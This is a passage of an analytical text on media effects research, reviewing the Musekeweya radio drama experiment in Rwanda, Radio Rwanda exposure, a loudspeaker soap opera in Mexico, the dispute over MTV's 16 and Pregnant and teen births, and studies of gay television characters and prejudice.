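Rwanda's government effectively prohibits open discussion of ethnicity, so *Musekeweya* uses two fictional communities to represent Hutus and Tutsis. Land runs short, the government favours one community, and power-hungry leaders incite the other to attack it. A young man and woman from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace in defiance of the leaders. Other characters teach lessons directly, such as a wise man who explains that violence builds up gradually and a healer who explains that traumatised people can recover.

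*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) reports a yearlong experiment in 12 communities. Eight came from the general population, two consisted of genocide survivors and two of Twa, a small minority. Paluck paired similar communities and randomly chose one in each pair to hear *Musekeweya*. The other heard *Urunana*, a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS. In both groups, people gathered to drink and listen together, so only the content of the programme differed.

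Paluck randomly selected 40 adults from official lists in each community, 480 people in all. Once a month Rwandan research assistants brought a portable stereo, played four 20-minute episodes and bought drinks, but never started or guided a discussion. Nearly everyone kept coming. *Musekeweya* was also on national radio, so Paluck asked the health groups not to listen to it for a year and promised them tapes afterwards. If some listened anyway, her estimates are too small.

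At the end of the year, interviewers read statements aloud and participants pointed to one of four circles, the smallest for strong disagreement and the largest for strong agreement. Paluck classed answers about the drama's lessons as personal beliefs, and answers about how people behave or should behave as perceived norms. Participants also discussed the same subjects in groups of ten, and researchers discreetly watched each community make a real decision.

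### What listeners said

Paluck estimated the effects in probits. One probit is one standard deviation on an assumed bell curve of opinion. The last column of the table converts each estimate into the change in the chance of agreeing for someone whose chance would otherwise have been 50%.

| Statement | Paluck's category | Effect of *Musekeweya*, in probits | A 50% chance of agreeing becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
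| People should speak up when they disagree | Norm | +0.29 | 61% |
| My children may marry outside our group | Norm | +0.28 | 61% |
| I should talk about painful experiences | Norm | +0.22 | 59% |
| It is not naive to trust | Norm | +0.14 | 56% |
| There is mistrust in my community | Norm | −0.10 (not significant) | 46% |
| Mass violence grows out of small acts | Belief | +0.04 (not significant) | 52% |
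| Marriage between groups contributes to peace | Belief | −0.12 (not significant) | 45% |
| Recovery from trauma is possible | Belief | −0.15 | 44% |

None of the drama's lessons became more widely accepted, and listeners became slightly less likely to believe that traumatised people can recover. In the group discussions, *Musekeweya* listeners blamed violence on "evil people" more often than listeners to the health drama did (17.4% of comments compared with 4.9%), although *Musekeweya* taught that ordinary people become violent. But they reported somewhat more empathy with prisoners, survivors, the poor and political leaders. The health drama had a similar pattern of effects. Its listeners were more likely to say that every pregnant woman should be tested for AIDS, but they knew no more about the disease.

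Some beliefs had little room to change. On the four-point scale, both groups already averaged 3.62 for the idea that mass violence grows out of small acts. But they averaged only about 2.8 for the idea that it comes suddenly, which the drama tried to correct. Listeners had lived through the violence, and one recalled that it "fell upon us like a sudden rain". Nearly a quarter rejected the lesson that passive bystanders share responsibility, and many of them described being unarmed and helpless against armed killers.

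### One stereo for forty people

The researchers also observed how each community made a decision at a farewell party. They gave each community one stereo and a set of tapes, and suggested that people decide together how to share them and pay for batteries. Two researchers pretended to finish their notes while they wrote down what people said. In the health groups, someone usually proposed giving everything to the local official, and the rest agreed. In the *Musekeweya* groups, others often objected to this and argued that the group should look after the stereo itself or elect someone to do it.

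In *Deference, Dissent, and Dispute Resolution* (2009), Paluck and Green analysed dissent in the same experiment, adding two prisons that held people accused or convicted of genocide crimes, for a total of 14 sites and 556 people. They studied dissent because many accounts of the genocide blame a Rwandan habit of obeying authority. Characters opposed their leaders or peers in 56% of *Musekeweya* episodes and in no *Urunana* episodes.

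A listener to the health programme with a 30% chance of strongly agreeing that one should speak up would have had an estimated 40% chance after a year of *Musekeweya* instead. The difference remained significant when each site counted as a single observation. *Musekeweya* listeners were also more candid in front of their neighbours. In private interviews, about 80% of participants in both conditions agreed that there was mistrust in their community. In group discussions, most comments from the health groups denied it, in line with the government's message of unity, but fewer than a fifth of comments from the *Musekeweya* groups did. Survivors, however, spoke openly of mistrust whichever programme they had heard.

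Paluck and Green also played unfinished scenes about refugees fleeing a famine and asked groups at eight sites to act out the ending. Every group welcomed the refugees. The health groups mostly looked to the government or aid organisations to provide for them (16 of 21 comments on the subject), while the *Musekeweya* groups offered to share what they had. Paluck and Green acknowledge that this was a performance, so it shows what people thought they ought to do.

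*Musekeweya* listeners were no more willing than health listeners to share beer with members of other groups, work with them or accept one as a son- or daughter-in-law. This doesn't fit easily with a simple account of reconciliation, since the same listeners had become less likely to tell their children to marry within the group. But the result is good evidence that they weren't just giving the researchers tolerant-sounding answers.

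In the Northwest, once the base of Hutu extremism and now under close government surveillance, neither group raised any objections about the stereo. *Musekeweya* listeners there were no more likely to say that people should speak up, though they talked more about cooperating. This could be chance, since the region had only one pair of communities, but a soap opera probably can't persuade people to speak out if they expect the authorities to punish them.

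### Did the questions measure norms?

The drama may have changed what listeners privately thought was right. Researchers often cite the experiment as proof that media change perceived norms and leave beliefs alone, but the interview questions don't quite support that. Most of the statements in Paluck's norm category are about what respondents think is right or what advice they give, not what other people do or approve of. Only the statement about mistrust in the community is clearly about other people, and the answers to it didn't change. Most of the statements in the belief category are claims about the causes of violence and the effects of trauma, and Paluck and Green call them factual beliefs.

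The group discussions are better evidence that perceived norms changed. Both sets of listeners admitted to mistrust in private and differed only when their neighbours could hear them, so they probably differed in what they thought they could say in public. In discussions of intermarriage, 27% of comments in the *Musekeweya* groups described a marriage as an example that changes how families and neighbours behave, compared with 5.7% in the health groups, where some comments described marriage as a purely private choice.

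### Six pairs of communities

The number of participants is less important than the number of communities, because Paluck assigned whole communities to a drama. People who listen together for a year influence one another, so their answers aren't independent. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With groups of 40 and a correlation of only 0.05, the 480 interviews would contain as much information as about 163 independent ones. Paluck reports that the correlations were low and barely affected her margins of error, but such corrections are unreliable with only 12 communities.

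Some of the findings, such as those from the stereo decisions, rest on little data. Each transcript received a point for a dissenting opinion and a point for an optimistic remark about cooperation. In the six pairs of ordinary, survivor and Twa communities, the *Musekeweya* groups had seven points for dissent and seven for cooperation, while the health groups had one for each. On dissent alone, two pairs tied and four favoured *Musekeweya*. If the drama had no effect, all four untied pairs would favour it one time in 16, so the evidence is suggestive but weaker than the paper's significance test implies. When both kinds of remark are counted together, all six pairs favoured *Musekeweya*, which would happen by chance one time in 64.

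Rwandans often listen to the radio in groups, and 83% of the participants without a radio said they listened this way. But forty people chosen by researchers, with free drinks and a visitor every month, are an unusually committed audience. *Musekeweya* could have a much smaller effect on a family that half-listens while cooking. Paluck also measured the effects at the end of the year of listening, so the experiment can't show how long they lasted.

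### Government radio and the problem of sincerity

Blouin and Mukand (2019), in *Erasing Ethnicity?*, studied exposure to the state station, Radio Rwanda, in everyday life. Since the genocide, President Paul Kagame's government has tried to replace ethnic identities with a Rwandan one, and the station promotes that policy. Hills block its signal from some villages. In 2013 and 2014 Blouin and Mukand recruited 438 farmers from 52 villages and compared villages with and without a signal in the same district, controlling for distance to the transmitters and past RTLM coverage. In a later telephone survey of 154 of the farmers, those in villages with a signal were about 40 percentage points more likely to listen to Radio Rwanda regularly.

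Researchers in Rwanda are not allowed to ask people their ethnicity, so Blouin and Mukand inferred it by asking about sources of income, including a government fund open only to Tutsi survivors. They then used several tasks that never mentioned ethnicity.

In a memory task, each farmer saw photographs of four Hutu and four Tutsi men and heard a neutral statement about each, such as that he liked long walks. A few minutes later the farmer had to match the statements to the photographs, earning a small payment for each correct answer. People who sort others by ethnicity tend to confuse one Tutsi with another, or one Hutu with another. If farmers guessed at random, about 42% of their errors would be of this kind, because three of the seven wrong photographs show men of the same ethnicity. The average share was 86%, and Blouin and Mukand estimate that it was 10 to 13 points lower in villages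 with Radio Rwanda.

Farmers in those villages were also about 16 points more likely to choose partners of the other ethnicity for a cooperative task. On a four-point scale, they reported about a quarter of a point more trust in people from "other communities", but not significantly more trust in people from their own.

These estimates depend heavily on statistical controls for district, distance, RTLM coverage and other characteristics. Villages without the signal averaged 85.5% same-ethnicity errors and the whole sample averaged 86%, so the raw difference between villages with and without the signal must have been close to zero, and the effect appears only after adjustment. The adjustment may well be right, since villages with Radio Rwanda were also more likely to have received RTLM, but it leaves more room for error than a randomised comparison. The estimate may also include the effect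 of *Musekeweya* itself, which Radio Rwanda broadcast.

It is also hard to know whether these people were sincere. Rwanda strictly enforces a law against "genocide ideology," and the ruling party has informants in the villages. Critics such as the political scientist Susan Thomson argue that people pretend to be reconciled to stay out of trouble. In another task, Blouin and Mukand gave a player 600 francs, about a day's wage, and let the player send any part of it to a stranger. They doubled whatever the player sent, and the stranger decided how much to return. The researchers kept some players' offers private and wrote others on a board for everyone to see.

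In private games between people of different ethnicities, players from villages that received Radio Rwanda offered 47% more than players from villages that didn't. Players without a signal offered over 25% more in public than in private, as one would expect if they were hiding distrust, while players with a signal offered about the same in both. Blouin and Mukand conclude that the broadcasts changed people's real attitudes.

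People who heard government radio every day might also have been more afraid that officials would learn of a private offer. The government had approved the research, and the researchers knew what each player offered. A frightened player would be generous in both versions of the game, so equal offers do not prove sincerity. The memory task is more convincing because participants did not know it would test their memory, and a person who wanted to look tolerant would have had difficulty choosing which men to confuse. But the task measures how readily people sort others by ethnicity, and someone who does so less readily could still resent a neighbour.

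### Common knowledge

Common knowledge, which may have helped RTLM coordinate militias, could also explain how a peaceful drama changes behaviour without changing people's own beliefs. Suppose everyone in a village wants to challenge an official's decision. A person who objects gains 1 if others join in and loses 2 if they don't. If p is the chance that others will join in, speaking up is worthwhile when p > 2(1 − p), which means p must be above two-thirds. If everyone puts the chance at one-half, nobody speaks up, even though everyone thinks the official is wrong.

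A loudspeaker in the village square can raise p more than leaflets can, because people can see each other hearing the message. This works even if listeners don't find the message persuasive, as long as they expect others to act on it.

Publicity makes coordination possible but doesn't guarantee it. If people expect everyone else to ignore a loudspeaker broadcast, they will ignore it too, and the silence will continue. A story about sympathetic people who speak up and succeed may help by leading listeners to expect that others will speak up. Expected reactions also affect whether people report a violent husband. According to *Silence Begets Violence* (2018), a drama campaign in Uganda made norms less hostile to people who reported violence against women, and the violence fell considerably.

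The forty listeners in Rwanda heard one another laugh and shout advice to the characters, so each learned how the others felt about a hero who defied his leaders. Paluck suggests that this shared awareness contributed to the drama's effect. The same forty people then decided about the stereo, which means the researchers tested behaviour only among people who already had that awareness. Their willingness to object in that group doesn't show that they would have objected at a meeting of the whole village.

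Listeners also talked to one another during and after the broadcasts. In both conditions they spent over 60% of their remaining time together discussing the programme, and participants told Paluck that they discussed it with other people at home. Discussion can lead a group to adopt a story's message as a local norm, but it can also strengthen the opinions the group already held. Neither Rwandan paper can isolate the effect of discussion, because every group was free to talk.

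Paluck tested the effect of discussion directly in an experiment in eastern Congo, published in 2010. A soap opera about reducing conflict aired in every area of the study, and in randomly chosen areas it was followed by a talk show that encouraged listeners to discuss it. People in those areas discussed it more, but they were also less tolerant, dwelt more on their grievances and were less willing to help people they disliked. So discussion doesn't always help, and its effect may depend on what people already want to say to one another.

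### A loudspeaker in Mexico

Nobody in the Rwandan experiment heard the drama alone. In *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, Arias (2018) compared private and public listening in San Bartolomé Quialana, a village of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, Mexico. He and UNESCO made a 57-minute soap opera in which a loving husband gradually becomes violent. The village loudspeaker broadcast it once, in 2013, but slopes blocked the sound in part of the village.

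Where people could hear the loudspeaker, Arias invited randomly chosen households to listen together in a cafeteria next to the town hall. Elsewhere, he had the recording delivered on CD to randomly chosen households. The fieldworkers hid the other CDs and presented the recording as an exclusive preview, so that families would not think their neighbours had it. The remaining households in each area served as comparisons. Over the next few days, interviewers surveyed 340 people in 200 households.

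The disc had no detectable effect on its listeners. The table compares households invited to the meeting with households that got the disc.

| Outcome | Meeting compared with disc |
|---|---|
| Says violence against women happens in the village | +0.35 standard deviations (p = 0.052) |
| Thinks the community sees it as a serious problem | +0.65 standard deviations |
| Expects the next generation of men to be less violent | −0.42 standard deviations |
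| Would intervene or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife | +20 percentage points |
| Signed a petition for a support group | +20 percentage points |

Only about a quarter of the invited households came to the cafeteria, though others heard the loudspeaker from home or the street. All the households with a disc reported playing it. The private listeners therefore had more reliable exposure but changed less, as we would expect if common knowledge mattered. The broadcast without an invitation also changed what people thought their community's attitudes were, but the evidence that it changed their actions was weaker. People probably became more pessimistic about the future because they learned how common the violence was, although Arias can't rule out that they feared a backlash.

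Arias chose households at random within each area, but the hills determined which area could hear the loudspeaker, so the comparison between public and private listening was not randomized. Households in the two areas had similar recorded characteristics, and the results were much the same among those within 300 metres of the town hall. Still, the study covered one village with a single division between areas, and its 200 households were split into four groups, so it could have missed a modest effect of the disc. Hearing the first soap opera ever made in the village over its loudspeaker was also a memorable event, whatever people inferred about their neighbours.

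Arias reports that the broadcast changed personal beliefs as well as perceived norms. He measured personal beliefs by asking whether violence against women happens in Quialana. The answers may reflect how willing people were to admit the problem rather than whether they thought the violence was wrong, so his results don't establish that public broadcasts change private convictions.

### When private exposure was enough

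The free newspapers in Virginia, the left-leaning online creators and Fox News all influenced people who received the message privately, mostly at home. A voter votes in secret and needs no one else to join in, so coordination matters much less than when someone challenges an official in public. Individual violence in the Rwandan genocide is also more consistent with persuasion than with coordination.

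The Saudi experiment with young husbands is harder for the common-knowledge theory to explain. Neighbours and relatives can see whether a woman works outside the home, yet men who privately learned how many others supported such work acted differently without knowing that anyone else had received the same information. A source that people consult alone, such as a chatbot, could have the same effect if its users trusted what it told them about other people's views.

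In the Mexican discs, too, listeners heard claims about what other people believed. Characters in Arias's script say that the citizens of Quialana believe beating women is wrong, but listeners who heard this in private did not change. They may have believed a character in a soap opera less than the Saudi men believed a count of real answers. They also heard the drama only once, for less than an hour, while the Rwandan listeners heard up to 16 hours over a year. Nobody has yet run the Rwandan experiment with half the listeners at home alone, which would show how much of *Musekeweya*'s effect came from the drama and how much from hearing it together.

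## Did MTV's 16 and Pregnant reduce teen births?

MTV launched the reality series *16 and Pregnant* across the United States on 11 June 2009. Unlike in the Rwandan and Mexican experiments, researchers could not decide who would be exposed to the programme. It followed pregnant teenagers through the last months of pregnancy and the first months of motherhood. *Media Influences on Social Outcomes* (Kearney and Levine, 2014) estimated that the show reduced teen births by 4.3% in the 18 months after its launch, which would be about a quarter of the national decline in that period. Three other economists then argued that the method can't support this conclusion.

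### Teen births were already falling

The American teen birth rate fell from 61.1 births per 1,000 girls aged 15 to 19 in 1991 to 24.2 in 2014, according to Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner's *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* (2016). The rate rose briefly between 2005 and 2007, then fell quickly as the Great Recession began, more than a year before *16 and Pregnant* first aired. Researchers still disagree about what caused the decline.

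Programmes designed to prevent teen pregnancy had a poor record. In 2010 the federal government gave $100 million to 102 such projects, most of which ran randomised evaluations, and few changed teenagers' sexual activity or use of contraception. Success by a commercial television show like *16 and Pregnant* would therefore be remarkable. Some people also doubted that the show discouraged pregnancy at all. PBS reported that a *Slate* writer objected, citing a study in which heavy viewers of the show and its spin-off, *Teen Mom*, had unrealistic views of teen pregnancy.

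### Predicting the audience from MTV's ratings

The show became available everywhere on the same day, but it was more popular in some places than in others. Comparing births in places with large and small audiences would be misleading, because people in a town where interest in teen pregnancy was growing might watch more and have fewer births anyway. Kearney and Levine therefore predicted each television market's audience from MTV's ratings among 12- to 24-year-olds in the year before the show. This predictor, which economists call an instrumental variable, works only if MTV's earlier popularity was unrelated to later changes in births, except through the show.

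The study compared teen births in 205 media markets from 2005 to 2010, dating each birth by the quarter of conception. Each extra point in MTV's rating before 16 and Pregnant began predicted about 1.5 extra points for the show and its spin-offs, and was associated with about 3.6% fewer births after the launch. Dividing 3.6 by 1.5 gives 2.4% fewer births for each point of the show's rating, so the overall reduction of 4.3% implies an average rating of about 1.8. An early version of the study put the reduction at 5.7%, or a third of the national decline, according to an abstract reposted by the blog Resource Connection (2014).

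The effect is large for the size of the audience. A rating point means 1% of the age group was watching. If one more girl in a hundred watched and never became pregnant, births would fall by about 1%, not 2.4%, unless she was much more likely than average to have a baby. But the ratings cover only one hour on Tuesday evenings, and MTV repeated episodes throughout the week, so many more girls probably saw some of the show. Others may have heard about it from friends.

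### Different markets, different trends

Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, reproduced the original results exactly but questioned whether teen births in markets with high and low MTV ratings would have followed parallel trends without the show.

Between 2005 and 2010, the teen birth rate fell by an average of 1.9% a year among white Americans, 2.9% among Black Americans and 6.3% among Hispanic Americans. MTV was more popular in markets with more Black residents. Black women and girls made up 7.6% of the female population in the quarter of markets with the lowest MTV ratings and 20.3% in the quarter with the highest. Kearney and Levine controlled for each market's current unemployment and racial and ethnic make-up, but not for the possibility that births were falling faster in some kinds of market than in others. When Jaeger and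 colleagues accounted for those different trends, the estimated effect of the show shrank.

| What the analysis allows | Change in births per rating point of the show |
|---|---|
| Same trend everywhere (original) | −2.4% |
| Trends that vary with unemployment in 2005 | −2.2% |
| Trends that vary with racial and ethnic make-up in 2005 | −0.8% (not significant) |
| Trends that vary with both | about −0.25% (not significant) |

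Controlling for unemployment alone hardly changes the estimate, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that controlling for either characteristic removes the effect. The recession may still matter, because it hit some groups harder than others. When Jaeger and colleagues let the effect of unemployment vary with a market's make-up, the estimate fell to −0.6%.

In *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*, Kearney and Levine objected that the data are too limited to support these models. Race is correlated with MTV's ratings, so a separate trend for each racial mix absorbs much of the variation needed to detect the show's effect. The objection is reasonable, because the margin of error around the estimate of −0.25% includes a reduction of nearly 2% per rating point, which is most of the effect Kearney and Levine reported. Jaeger and colleagues wrote at one point that the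 show "had no meaningful effect", but their estimates are too imprecise to show that.

Kearney and Levine's best reply is that their original method finds a significant reduction in births to white teenagers. Before the show, these births moved roughly in parallel across markets with different MTV ratings, even in the critics' graph. A faster decline among Hispanic teenagers would not obviously explain the reduction among white teenagers. Jaeger and colleagues answered by giving every market its own straight-line trend, which turned the 2.4% reduction into a 1.0% increase. But the margin of error around that increase runs from about −2% to +4%, so it still allows for a reduction nearly as large as the original one.

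### Effects before the show existed

If the method works, it should show no effect when researchers pretend the show started earlier than it did. Jaeger and colleagues invented 11 start dates between 2005 and early 2008. For each, they used the 18 quarters before the date and the six starting with it, the same lengths as in the original study. Every window ended before the show first aired. All 11 estimates were negative. Nine were significant at the 10% level, and five of those at the 5% level. The table compares two of the invented dates with the real one.

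| Launch | Change in births per rating point | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, third quarter of 2005 | −1.6% | 0.8 |
| Invented, first quarter of 2007 | −2.2% | 1.0 |
| Real, third quarter of 2009 | −2.4% | 0.9 |

The 11 tests overlap heavily, so they are much weaker evidence than 11 independent failures would be, and none remains significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. But the method finds almost the same effect in 2007 as in 2009, so it is probably picking up a trend unrelated to the show.

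Kearney and Levine had answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* (2016). They accepted that trends differed between markets in the mid-2000s but said the differences were not significant in the years they had studied. When they tested a made-up launch date at the start of 2008, they found 1.3% fewer births per point of MTV's rating, compared with 3.6% for the real launch, and the smaller figure was not significant. But its margin of error ran from about 4.6% fewer births to 2.0% more, so the test could not rule out a false effect as large as the one they estimated for the real launch.

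They also argued that births dropped abruptly when the show began, by more than any earlier trend would explain. Their published figures partly support this. Before the launch, births in markets with high MTV ratings were already falling relative to other markets. By a rough calculation, extending that trend in a straight line to the end of 2010 accounts for about half of the 2.4% and leaves about 1.2% unexplained.

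A more formal version of this adjustment gives each market its own curved trend. When Jaeger and colleagues used it in their 2016 paper, the estimate for 2005–2010 shrank only to −1.6%, which was still significant and would imply a reduction of about 2.9% in teen births. Kearney and Levine point out that this adjustment also removes most of the false effects, and that Jaeger and colleagues left it out of the 2018 version. These results are the strongest evidence for Kearney and Levine's position, but they depend on the years chosen. With data from 2001 to 2012, Jaeger and colleagues' estimate was about −0.8% and no longer significant.

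### Tweets and searches

Kearney and Levine also looked for signs that viewers had become more interested in avoiding pregnancy. In weeks when MTV aired new episodes, the share of tweets mentioning "birth control" was about 12% higher on the day of an episode and 23% higher the next day than on other days. Tweets about abortion also rose. According to Religion News Service, Kearney told NPR that thousands of tweets said things like "Watching 16 and Pregnant reminds me to take my birth control." Such tweets are good evidence that viewers thought about contraception while watching, but they don't show that anyone started using it, because a girl who needs a reminder to take her pills already has them.

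In *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant* (2019), Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner reanalysed these data. The original comparison used only 336 of the 1,461 days. When they included the rest, tweets about birth control were less common on the days of new episodes than in the months before the show existed. They put the drop at about 45%, but they converted the logarithm incorrectly, and the correct figure is about 31%. The number of tweets also grew enormously over those years, and the people writing them probably changed, which weakens this comparison. When they compared only days within the show's seasons, corrected Kearney and Levine's broadcast dates and gave every day equal weight, the rise in these tweets on the day after an episode remained significant, but the rise on the day itself did not. In Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner's 2016 paper, both rises disappeared once they controlled for the day of the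 week and the month. Two-thirds of the episodes first aired on a Tuesday, so an ordinary weekly pattern on Twitter could look like an effect of the show.

The Google data never supported the link at the national level, even in Kearney and Levine's analysis. New episodes led to many more searches for the show's title, but not for how to get birth control or an abortion. Kearney and Levine later called the social-media evidence secondary, which surprised Jaeger and colleagues because that evidence made up half of the original data analysis.

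### Why parallel trends need an explanation

In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences* (2019), Kahn-Lang and Lang used the dispute to discuss the method more generally. They argue that statistical tests can't replace an explanation of why two groups started at different levels but would have followed the same trend. Boys and girls, for example, grow at similar rates for years, and a researcher who knew nothing about puberty would expect that to continue. When girls started growing faster at around 11, the researcher might attribute the change to whatever had happened to them that year.

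Even if births in high- and low-rating markets had followed parallel trends before 2009, the recession could have pushed them apart just as the show began. Kahn-Lang and Lang also thought Kearney and Levine's test for earlier trends was too weak. Before the launch, the differences between the two groups of markets were all positive and shrinking, which suggests a steady drift that a test designed to detect drift might have found. Kahn-Lang and Lang recommended checking whether the data could rule out a trend large enough to explain the whole effect.

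They agree with Kearney and Levine that a longer history isn't necessarily a better guide than a short one, and that adding separate trends can hide a real effect. In their invented example, a policy has no effect for two years and then raises an outcome, so its average effect over the whole period is 1. Adding separate trends gives an estimate of −0.5, because the late rise looks like part of the treated group's trend.

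Kearney and Levine measured births in logarithms, so they also assumed that births would have fallen by the same percentage everywhere without the show. Kahn-Lang and Lang call this assumption neither obviously right nor obviously wrong. If unintended pregnancies were the only ones becoming rarer, and they made up a larger share of pregnancies in markets with high birth rates, births there would have fallen by a larger percentage even without the show.

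### One launch date for the whole country

Globo reached Brazilian towns over more than two decades, and cable reached Indian villages in different years, so researchers could compare places with and without the signal in the same year. The launch of *16 and Pregnant* left no such comparison group. A separate study by Jennifer Trudeau (2016) compared younger teenagers with women a few years older, but Jaeger and colleagues object that the older women could watch the show too.

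When a programme reaches everyone at once, researchers can only compare people who chose to watch more with people who chose to watch less. They can't separate the programme's nationwide effect from other changes at the same time. If newspaper stories about the show made teenagers everywhere more cautious by the same amount, Kearney and Levine's method would treat that change as part of the national trend, along with the recession, and leave it out of the estimate. The same problem would arise for a chatbot released everywhere on one day.

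Kearney and Levine still maintain that their study is strong evidence of a sizeable reduction, though they say future research could change their minds. Jaeger and colleagues accept that the show may have affected births but say nobody has shown that it did. Their case is stronger because the original estimate depends so much on how researchers model the earlier trends. Most of the evidence is consistent with either an effect half the published size or no effect.

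Better audience data would make the show's effect easier to estimate. Kearney and Levine gave each market a single rating, averaged over months from 2009 to 2012, so a girl who conceived in August 2009 was matched partly with ratings for episodes that MTV hadn't yet made. The average also hides the show's growth, since its ratings nearly tripled in the first year. With separate ratings for each quarter, for younger and older teenagers and for repeats, researchers could check whether births fell most where and when the audience grew. But because viewers chose to watch, the places where the audience grew might also have differed in other ways that affected births.

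MTV could have solved this problem by launching the show a year later in some randomly chosen markets. An experiment with individual girls would have to be very large, because births are rare. If 5% of the comparison group gave birth over 18 months, researchers would need about 160,000 girls in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 4.3% reduction. A smaller experiment could measure whether viewers started using contraception, which researchers can't tell from the tweets.

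## Do gay characters on television reduce prejudice?

Researchers have tested whether television reduces prejudice by showing people a programme and giving them a questionnaire when it ends. On average, these experiments find that likeable minority characters make viewers somewhat less prejudiced against that minority. But a study of 14 Latin American countries found that approval of gay people fell soon after new telenovelas with LGBTQ characters went on air.

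### From meeting people to watching them

In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that prejudice is a hasty generalisation, which people can unlearn by getting to know members of the group they dislike. He thought this worked best between people of equal status who had common goals and no opposition from those in authority. Two years later Donald Horton and Richard Wohl observed that radio, television and film give audiences the illusion of knowing a performer personally, which they called para-social interaction.

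Schiappa, Gregg and Hewes (2005) argued in *The Parasocial Contact Hypothesis* that viewers judge television characters much as they judge acquaintances. Someone who watches a gay character for weeks gets to know him and may come to like or respect him. It then becomes uncomfortable to keep believing that gay men in general are unpleasant, and the viewer can end the discomfort by changing that belief. Schiappa and his colleagues doubted that equal status or common goals, which had been proposed as conditions for face-to-face contact to reduce prejudice, mattered much to someone watching television. But they expected parasocial contact to reduce prejudice only if viewers repeatedly saw different minority characters and liked them.

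The effect should be largest among people who rarely meet members of the minority. Television may also avoid a risk of meeting in person. Schiappa told KPBS (2015) that people can feel threatened when they meet someone unlike those they normally deal with, and so may become more prejudiced.

### Three studies of students

In 2003 Schiappa and his colleagues showed ten episodes of *Six Feet Under*, a drama with two prominent gay characters, to students taking a university course on the series. Their other two studies were randomised experiments. In one, half of 160 students watched three episodes of *Queer Eye for the Straight Guy*, in which five gay men make over a straight man. In the other, about half of 61 students watched a stand-up show that Eddie Izzard performed in women's clothes, while the rest heard a lecture on public speaking. This second experiment measured prejudice against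 "transvestites" rather than gay men. Higher scores in the table mean less prejudice.

| Programme | Compared with | Comparison score | Score after viewing | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Six Feet Under* | Students on the same course before viewing | 19.1 | 21.4 | 0.4 |
| *Queer Eye* | Students randomly chosen not to view | 48.7 | 55.9 | 0.5 |
| Eddie Izzard | Students randomly chosen to hear the lecture | 42.9 | 47.5 | 0.3 |

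The *Six Feet Under* result is the weakest because the study had no control group, so anything else that happened during those five weeks could have changed the students' attitudes. Schiappa and colleagues also treated the earlier average as exact, although it came from only 56 students. By a rough calculation, allowing for its margin of error reduces the change from 4.4 standard errors to about 2.2, which is still statistically significant but much weaker evidence.

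The *Queer Eye* experiment was better designed. Only half the students answered the questionnaire two weeks beforehand, so the researchers could check whether answering it once affected later answers, and they found no sign that it did. Viewers with no close gay friends improved by 6.6 points and those with at least one by 4.1, as the hypothesis predicts, though the difference was barely significant. The *Six Feet Under* study had found no such pattern.

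The students had just watched three episodes about gay men, so they could probably guess why they were being asked about gay men, and they may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But their attitudes to lesbians did not change, which is some evidence that they were not simply trying to sound tolerant.

It is less clear that liking a character caused the change. Students who found Izzard more appealing had better attitudes afterwards, but their attitudes hadn't improved more than other students'. Izzard also told the audience that most transvestites are heterosexual, so some students may have changed their views because they learned this. Yao, Ellithorpe and colleagues (2023), in *Tidying Up Attitudes, Queer Eye Style*, tested several possible links between a newer version of *Queer Eye* and attitudes to gay men. Only social attraction, roughly the feeling that someone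 would make a good friend, was significant.

### Will & Grace

The sitcom *Will & Grace*, about a gay lawyer who shares a New York apartment with a straight woman, ran from 1998 to 2006. By spring 2001 it averaged 17.3 million viewers a week, according to the website The State of SIE. In 2012 Joe Biden, then vice president, said the show had probably done more than almost anything else to educate Americans about gay people.

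Schiappa, Gregg and Hewes surveyed 245 university students about *Will & Grace*. Students who watched it more often were less prejudiced against gay men, as were those who felt more involved with its characters. The link with involvement was strongest among students with few or no gay acquaintances and was not significant among those with three or more gay friends. The survey can't establish that the show reduced prejudice, because students who disliked gay men may have avoided it.

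Bond and Compton (2015), in *Gay On-Screen*, tried to account for this self-selection. They asked 342 heterosexual students how often they watched programmes with gay characters and whether they supported gay equality in matters such as marriage and adoption. They also measured the students' interest in such programmes by asking how likely they would be to watch four invented ones about gay people. After controlling for this interest, religiosity, gay friends and other characteristics, they found that students whose viewing was one standard deviation above average were about 0.22 standard deviations more supportive. Total television viewing was not significantly related to support.

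Bond and Compton concluded that self-selection was a less likely explanation, but they controlled for it using students' interest in four imaginary programmes, which is a rough measure of why someone watches real ones. Supportive students may, for example, watch a show because their friends do. The control could also remove part of a real effect if watching gay characters made students want to see more of them. Bond and Compton acknowledge that a single survey can't show whether the viewing or the support came first.

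### What the pooled studies found

*Meta-Analysis on Mediated Contact and Prejudice* (Banas, Bessarabova and Massey, 2020) combined 79 results from 21,857 people on contact with various groups through the media. Positive portrayals were associated with less prejudice (r = −.23) and negative portrayals with more (r = .31). If half the people in a study saw a positive portrayal and half did not, a randomly chosen viewer would be less prejudiced than a randomly chosen non-viewer about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the portrayal made no difference. For negative portrayals, the viewer would be more prejudiced about 68% of the time.

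The harmful effect looks larger than the beneficial one, but the difference was not statistically significant. For face-to-face contact, Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues found in *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact* that bad experiences do outweigh good ones, especially when people are free to avoid the contact, as television viewers nearly always are.

Experiments produced stronger effects than surveys. Self-selection therefore can't be the whole explanation, because it would produce an association in surveys but no effect in experiments. The experimental effects may be stronger partly because experimenters often question a captive audience straight after the programme, while survey respondents may half-watch a series for years among many other influences. *Meta-Analysis on Mediated Contact and Prejudice* also reports that longer exposure had no larger effect, which is hard to reconcile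 with a theory in which viewers gradually get to know a character.

The figure for positive portrayals is close to the correlation of −.21 that an earlier review found for contact in person. It would be surprising if watching a sitcom reduced prejudice as much as having a gay colleague, and the similarity is probably due in part to how soon researchers measured the effects. The evidence on contact in person is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. *Contact hypothesis reevaluated*, by Paluck, Green and Green, found only 27 studies that assigned contact at random and measured prejudice some time later.

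### When young viewers reacted with disgust

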